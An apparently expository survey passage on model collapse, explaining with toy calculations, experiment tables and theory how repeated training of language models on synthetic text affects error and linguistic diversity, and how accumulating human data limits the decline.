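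Greenstein and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model on their data and on equally large datasets from two earlier methods. The model trained on their data did about 7 percentage points better on a standard function-calling benchmark. When they tested each pair of models on data from the method that neither had trained on, theirs led by about 4 points. The datasets were the same size, so quantity doesn't explain the gain, but their method also chooses more confusing wrong functions for the model to reject, which could account for some of it.

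## Repeated training on a model's own output

In most of the experiments so far, a model wrote text and another model learned from it once. If developers repeat the cycle, each new model learns from text that has already lost some variety, and its own output may lose a little more. Researchers usually call this decline *model collapse*, though they disagree about how much decline the term requires.

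### Copying word frequencies

Imagine a language model that knows only how often each word occurs. It writes n words at random according to those frequencies, and the next model copies the frequencies in that sample. If a word has frequency p, its new frequency p′ equals p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Therefore

E[p′²] = p² + p(1 − p)/n.

Summing over all words gives the expected Simpson index, D = Σp², of the next generation:

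E[D′] = D + (1 − D)/n, or 1 − E[D′] = (1 − D)(1 − 1/n).

The version of the index that rises with diversity, 1 − D, is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each generation. With n = 1,000, about 90% of the diversity remains after 100 generations (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Halving it would take almost 700 generations.

Rare words disappear much sooner. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first sample, and once its frequency is zero it never returns. It has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations and about a 2% chance of surviving 100. The average frequency of such words, counting the lost ones, doesn't change, so those that survive 100 generations become about 50 times as common on average. These changes have little effect on the Simpson index.

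This toy case leaves out much, including context, word pieces, the model's mistakes and the human text that developers add between generations.

The toy model also samples without bias towards likely words, while real systems often sample at a temperature below 1, which favours them. Suppose each generation learns its training text perfectly but samples at a temperature of 0.9. Every round raises the odds between two words to the power 1/0.9. A 60/40 choice between "beginning" and "start" becomes 76/24 after ten generations and 97/3 after twenty, even with unlimited text. A small bias in decoding can therefore remove variety much faster than chance does.

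### Experiments with small language models

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They trained the next model on these continuations, then repeated the process with each new model's output.

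When the later generations kept none of the original articles, perplexity on human test text rose from 20 to 28. (The paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the first fine-tuned model, so the starting point is unclear.) When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. But those runs went through the data ten times instead of five, so the human text may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

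The model's text became both more predictable and more erratic. The first model would have assigned a high probability to most of it, but would almost never have produced some of the rest. Given a passage about medieval churches, the first model wrote about churches, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits of different colours. Penalising repetition made the model perform worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

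Shumailov and colleagues generated all this text with beam search, which reduces variety even in a single round, so their experiment combines the effects of beam search and repeated training.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter OPT model on human news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories, then had it write a new training set of the same size. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on that set, and continued this way for six generations.

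The table shows three of their measures, all as percentages. The first is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. The other two are the average distance between parse trees and the average distance between sentence embeddings.

| Text | Measure | Human | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Different three-word sequences | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries | Syntactic diversity | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
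| News summaries | Semantic diversity | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | Different three-word sequences | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts | Syntactic diversity | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts | Semantic diversity | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Different three-word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Stories | Syntactic diversity | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories | Semantic diversity | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

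Wording became less varied in all three tasks, while the variety of meanings hardly changed. Syntactic diversity fell by more than half for stories but did not fall consistently for abstracts.

Much of the loss in word variety came before any model had trained on synthetic text. Generation 1 was trained only on human text, yet for stories it accounts for more than four fifths of the total drop in distinct three-word sequences. Between generations 1 and 6, this measure fell by only 13% for stories, compared with 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines fastest in stories, the most creative task, but that is true of syntax and not of three-word sequences. The stories also had the loosest decoding settings, with a temperature of 0.7 against 0.3 for the summaries, which may have helped preserve their variety.

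The team then tried two changes to the story experiment. In one, they added human stories not used to train any earlier generation, which they describe as about a fifth of each training set. This barely slowed the decline in variety. In the other, they discarded the 20% of synthetic stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English, and variety fell considerably faster. Filters of this kind tend to keep common phrasing and remove unusual phrasing.

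Human text thus helped a lot in one experiment and very little in the other. But the two teams measured different things, and a model can still predict human text fairly well while its own writing becomes repetitive.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing human data

In both of these experiments, synthetic text replaced most or all of the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier text. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of very simple children's stories, and had each model generate as much text as the original set contained. They then trained the next model either on the new text alone or on the original stories plus the synthetic text from every earlier model.

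The table gives the loss on test stories.

| Model | Temperature | First model | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.0 | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

When new data replaced the old data in each generation, the loss kept rising. By the tenth generation, the small GPT-2 had a loss of 2.91 at a temperature of 1 and 9.85 at 0.3. A loss of 9.85 corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with 6 for the first model in the series. When the team added the new data to the old instead, the loss fell slightly.

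Part of that improvement probably came from training on more text for more steps. To check whether this explained the whole difference, the team replaced the data with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The fourth GPT-2 then had a loss of 2.18, lower than with ordinary replacement but still higher than the first model's.

TinyStories is an odd choice of "real" data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. The experiment shows that keeping the original text protects a model's ability to predict similar text, but it doesn't test how well human variety survives. Keeping the original data worked less well in the same paper's image experiment, where test error rose slowly even when the model trained on the original photographs of faces and all the synthetic faces generated since. The model still generated both men and women, but glasses and other accessories largely disappeared.

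### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain their result with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an output. Suppose the true relationship has weights w*, and each generation adds T examples, each with d inputs and an output that includes random noise of variance σ². Every generation reuses the same inputs but generates new outputs by adding fresh noise to the predictions of the latest fitted weights.

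Let wₙ be the weights after n generations, and let eₙ₊₁ be the error that the next batch's noise would cause if a model trained on that batch alone. When the new batch replaces the old data,

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + eₙ₊₁,

so the errors pile up at full size. When the new batch joins n earlier ones, the old batches together still give wₙ, while the new batch gives wₙ + eₙ₊₁. The average over all n + 1 batches is

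wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + eₙ₊₁/(n + 1).

Each new error therefore counts for less than the one before. The expected squared error of the first model is s = σ²d/(T − d − 1). With replacement, it grows to s·n. With accumulation, it is

s · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds s·π²/6, or about 1.64s. Replacing the data with a synthetic set that grows in step gives s · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which has no limit but grows very slowly. After 100 generations, the three methods multiply the first model's error by 100, 1.63 and 5.2 respectively.

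The same calculation works for the toy model of word frequencies. If each generation adds its 1,000 words to a pool and the next copies the frequencies of the whole pool, expected diversity never falls below about 99.8% of its original value. A word in the first sample can't vanish, because that sample stays in the pool. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the theory of accumulating data. Josef Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), analysed regression and repeated fitting of a bell curve, and proved that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data remain.

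Even with bounded error, the final model in the regression is up to 64% worse than one trained on the original data alone, so a developer who could identify the synthetic batches would do better to leave them out. The bound also requires each model to train on the entire pool. When Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size subset, test loss rose slowly from one generation to the next.

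### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. In the regression setting it studies, even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, give a version of this result that makes the reason fairly easy to see. Human examples follow weights w₁ and synthetic examples follow slightly wrong weights w₂. If a share p of the training data is synthetic, then with endless data the model settles on a blend,

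w₁ + p(w₂ − w₁).

More data removes random noise but can't remove the bias, because the share of wrong examples stays the same. The squared error that remains is proportional to p², where p is the synthetic share of the data. If training on synthetic data alone would leave a squared error of 1, a 10% share leaves roughly 0.01 and a share of one in a thousand leaves roughly a millionth. By this formula, even a very small synthetic share limits how far the error can fall, but the limit would be noticeable only in an extremely accurate model.

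Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with a fixed amount of real data and ask whether error grows without limit over many generations. Dohmatob and colleagues look at a single mixture and ask whether error keeps falling towards zero as the amount of data grows. Both results can hold, because error can stop falling without ever starting to rise.

The same distinction applies to claims about small amounts of human text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a bell curve fitted repeatedly to purely synthetic data drifts ever further from the original, then argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. So 1% real data may prevent runaway decline even if 0.1% synthetic data prevents further improvement. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also finds that, in its simple statistical model, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse. When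 the training data includes real data, whether the model stays close to the original depends on how much synthetic data developers add.

Li and Zou also show that changing the order of training can remove the error floor. If the model trains on all the synthetic examples first and then on human examples, the synthetic data affects only the starting point of the second stage. With enough human examples, the effect of that starting point fades and the error approaches zero. If the two kinds are mixed, the synthetic examples keep introducing error until training ends, and the harm may be greater for larger models.

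This theorem applies to linear regression where the synthetic data has correct inputs but wrong outputs. It agrees with the results of *Tag-less Back-Translation*, which used the same training order. The theorem doesn't show whether the last stage of a large language model's training is long enough to undo the habits learned in the first.

Another remedy is to choose the synthetic data carefully. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) develops a theory of how much curation a language model needs to keep improving over many rounds of training. Its analysis borrows from boosting, a technique that combines very weak predictors into an accurate one. Guo and colleagues' filter shows that selecting for quality can reduce variety, so the selection criteria matter.

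### Eight definitions of collapse

Much of the remaining dispute is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions:

- a catastrophic rise in error on real data
- any rise in that error
- error that grows without limit over the generations
- variety that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how much a model gains from more data
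- the loss or blending of whole categories of content
- the loss of rare content
- the appearance of content that real data would never contain

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression counts as collapse under the second definition, since error rises by up to 64%, but not under the third. The same is true of an experiment on an image generator, whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it interpreted the result as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

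Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare content. One of their theorems shows that when a bell curve is fitted repeatedly, its spread shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's centre drifts, not because its tails vanish. In an earlier version of the language-model experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, a real but limited loss.

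*Position* shares several authors with the accumulation experiments, so it isn't a neutral source. Its forecast is still fairly mixed. It predicts that error will not rise catastrophically or without limit in models trained on the web, but that rare content will disappear. It treats the amount and speed of that loss as unknown.

They also estimate how long collapse would take. In the toy case of copied frequencies, the number of generations before only one word remains grows in proportion to the sample size. Given the roughly one quadrillion tokens of human text in existence, they calculate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That is a reasonable answer to the most alarming predictions, but some rare words disappear in the first generation however large the sample is. A larger sample only makes the words at risk rarer.

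### Which structures disappear

Word counts don't capture changes in how sentences are constructed. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Ming Liu (2026) tracked 17 features of grammar and style in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each round, each model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them, with no human text added. Liu ran ten rounds, producing eleven generations including the original model.

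Before measuring any changes, Liu sorted the features into four levels by how much sentence structure they require. Level 0 contains words and punctuation that a writer can insert almost anywhere, such as "however". Level 1 features need one local relation, level 2 features need clause structure, and level 3 contains only the subjunctive, as in "if she were here". The table shows some of the changes per token of text in GPT-2, the smallest model.

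| Feature | Level | Change over eleven generations |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tenses | 1 | +80% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −64% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Passives | 2 | −56% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −28% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +2% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

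Standard measures of complexity and diversity rose at the same time, even though questions almost vanished from the text. Parse trees became 45% deeper, words 25% longer, and the type-token ratio over 100-word stretches rose by 10%. Judged by these figures alone, the text would seem to have become richer.

The type-token ratio is somewhat suspect. It reached 98%, meaning that almost no word occurred twice in a stretch of 100, whereas ordinary English prose often repeats words like "the" and "of". Liu's decoding settings penalized repeated tokens, and every generation learned from text written under that penalty, so the models may simply have learned to avoid repetition. This would also explain why Guo and colleagues, who measured variety over much larger samples, found that it fell steadily.

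Features that need more structure did tend to decline more, but the evidence varies by model. The table below shows the correlation between a feature's level and how fast it declined, and the last four columns give the average change at each level.

| Model | Correlation | p-value | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.37 | 0.14 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
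| Pythia, 410 million | 0.61 | 0.01 | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0.56 | 0.02 | – | – | – | – |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.50 | 0.04 | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.71 | 0.002 | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

For GPT-2 alone, the correlation is not significant, since one that strong would occur by chance about one time in seven. Pooling all five models gives a correlation of 0.54 (p < 0.000001), but this counts the same 17 features five times. Averaging each feature over the models is fairer and still gives a convincing correlation of 0.66 (p = 0.004).

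The models share an ordering of features rather than a collapse. In the largest model, features at levels 2 and 3 hardly changed on average, while surface markers multiplied. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, questions became 44% more common and parentheses 723% more common, which Liu attributes to the model falling into the style of web forums. The sharp loss of questions occurred mainly in GPT-2. All 32 prompts were also openings of statements, which discouraged questions from the start.

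As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text in each generation. No feature changed much, so continued training alone doesn't cause the shift. Decoding does seem to matter, because the surface markers multiplied only under the original settings. With plain sampling at a temperature of 1, five generations of training lowered level 2 features by 26.5% and features at levels 0 and 1 by about 11% each, so the more complex structures still declined faster.

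Samples missing rare features by chance can't explain these losses. GPT-2 began with five or six detected passives per thousand tokens, or roughly 4,000 in each generation's training set. Chance alone would change that count by only a percent or two per round, so something must have repeatedly favoured other constructions. A feature's initial frequency (pooled correlation 0.23) also predicted its decline much less well than its level did.

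The levels are debatable. Liu places irregular past tenses such as "went" at level 2 and regular ones such as "walked" at level 1, although both have the same grammatical function. The pooled result still holds when these forms are moved to a different level. Some of the counts are also rough, since the passive detector found only about a third of the passives. But its accuracy was similar in early and late generations, so the missed passives probably didn't create the trend.

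### Machine-written text on the web

How much of this applies to real models depends partly on how much web text machines have already written. Machine translation is the older source of such text. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues collected billions of sentences that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web. About 57% of these sentences belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. Translations in those sets were generally of lower quality, which suggests that machines produced many of them.

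The collection included only sentences that had a translation, so that 57% is not a share of the whole web. Thompson and colleagues concluded, however, that machine translations make up a large part of the online text in languages that have little of it. Much of this translated text appears to come from low-quality English pages that were translated into many languages at once.

Text from chatbots is harder to count. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an early 2024 estimate by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which implies that ChatGPT wrote about a thousandth as many words per day as all of humanity. Most of those words were seen only by the user who prompted them, not published online, and usage has grown greatly since. Guo and colleagues declined to estimate the share of synthetic text online because no detector was reliable enough.

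### How far real training resembles the experiments

Developers keep the human text they have, so their practice is closer to accumulation than to replacement. Meta trained its first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion, and older web crawls remain available to anyone who kept a copy. When developers use trillions of synthetic tokens, as Arcee did, they rewrite most of that text from human documents, which supply new content in every round.

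The models in these experiments also differ from those involved in real training. Shumailov, Guo and Liu's models were small, wrote rather badly and learned only from their own output or that of a close copy. Machine-generated text on the web comes from many companies' models, and people choose which of it to publish. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few studies have examined the long-term effects of models training on each other's output. Different models could restore some of what the others lose, but they could also reinforce habits they share, such as opening an email with the same five words.

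Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the decline. Most used base models, while much of the synthetic text in circulation comes from tuned assistants, which write less varied text to start with. Developers also filter their data heavily for quality, and in Guo and colleagues' experiment a quality filter sped up the loss of variety. No developer trains on all of the growing web, so the more realistic case may be Kazdan and colleagues' experiment with fixed-size subsets, in which models still declined, but more slowly.

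English has so much older human text that model output is unlikely to replace it in training data. But if most of a language's web pages are machine translations, a crawl of them may contain little human writing to accumulate. The next translation system for that language would then learn partly from earlier systems' output on the target side, where errors and missing words do the most damage.
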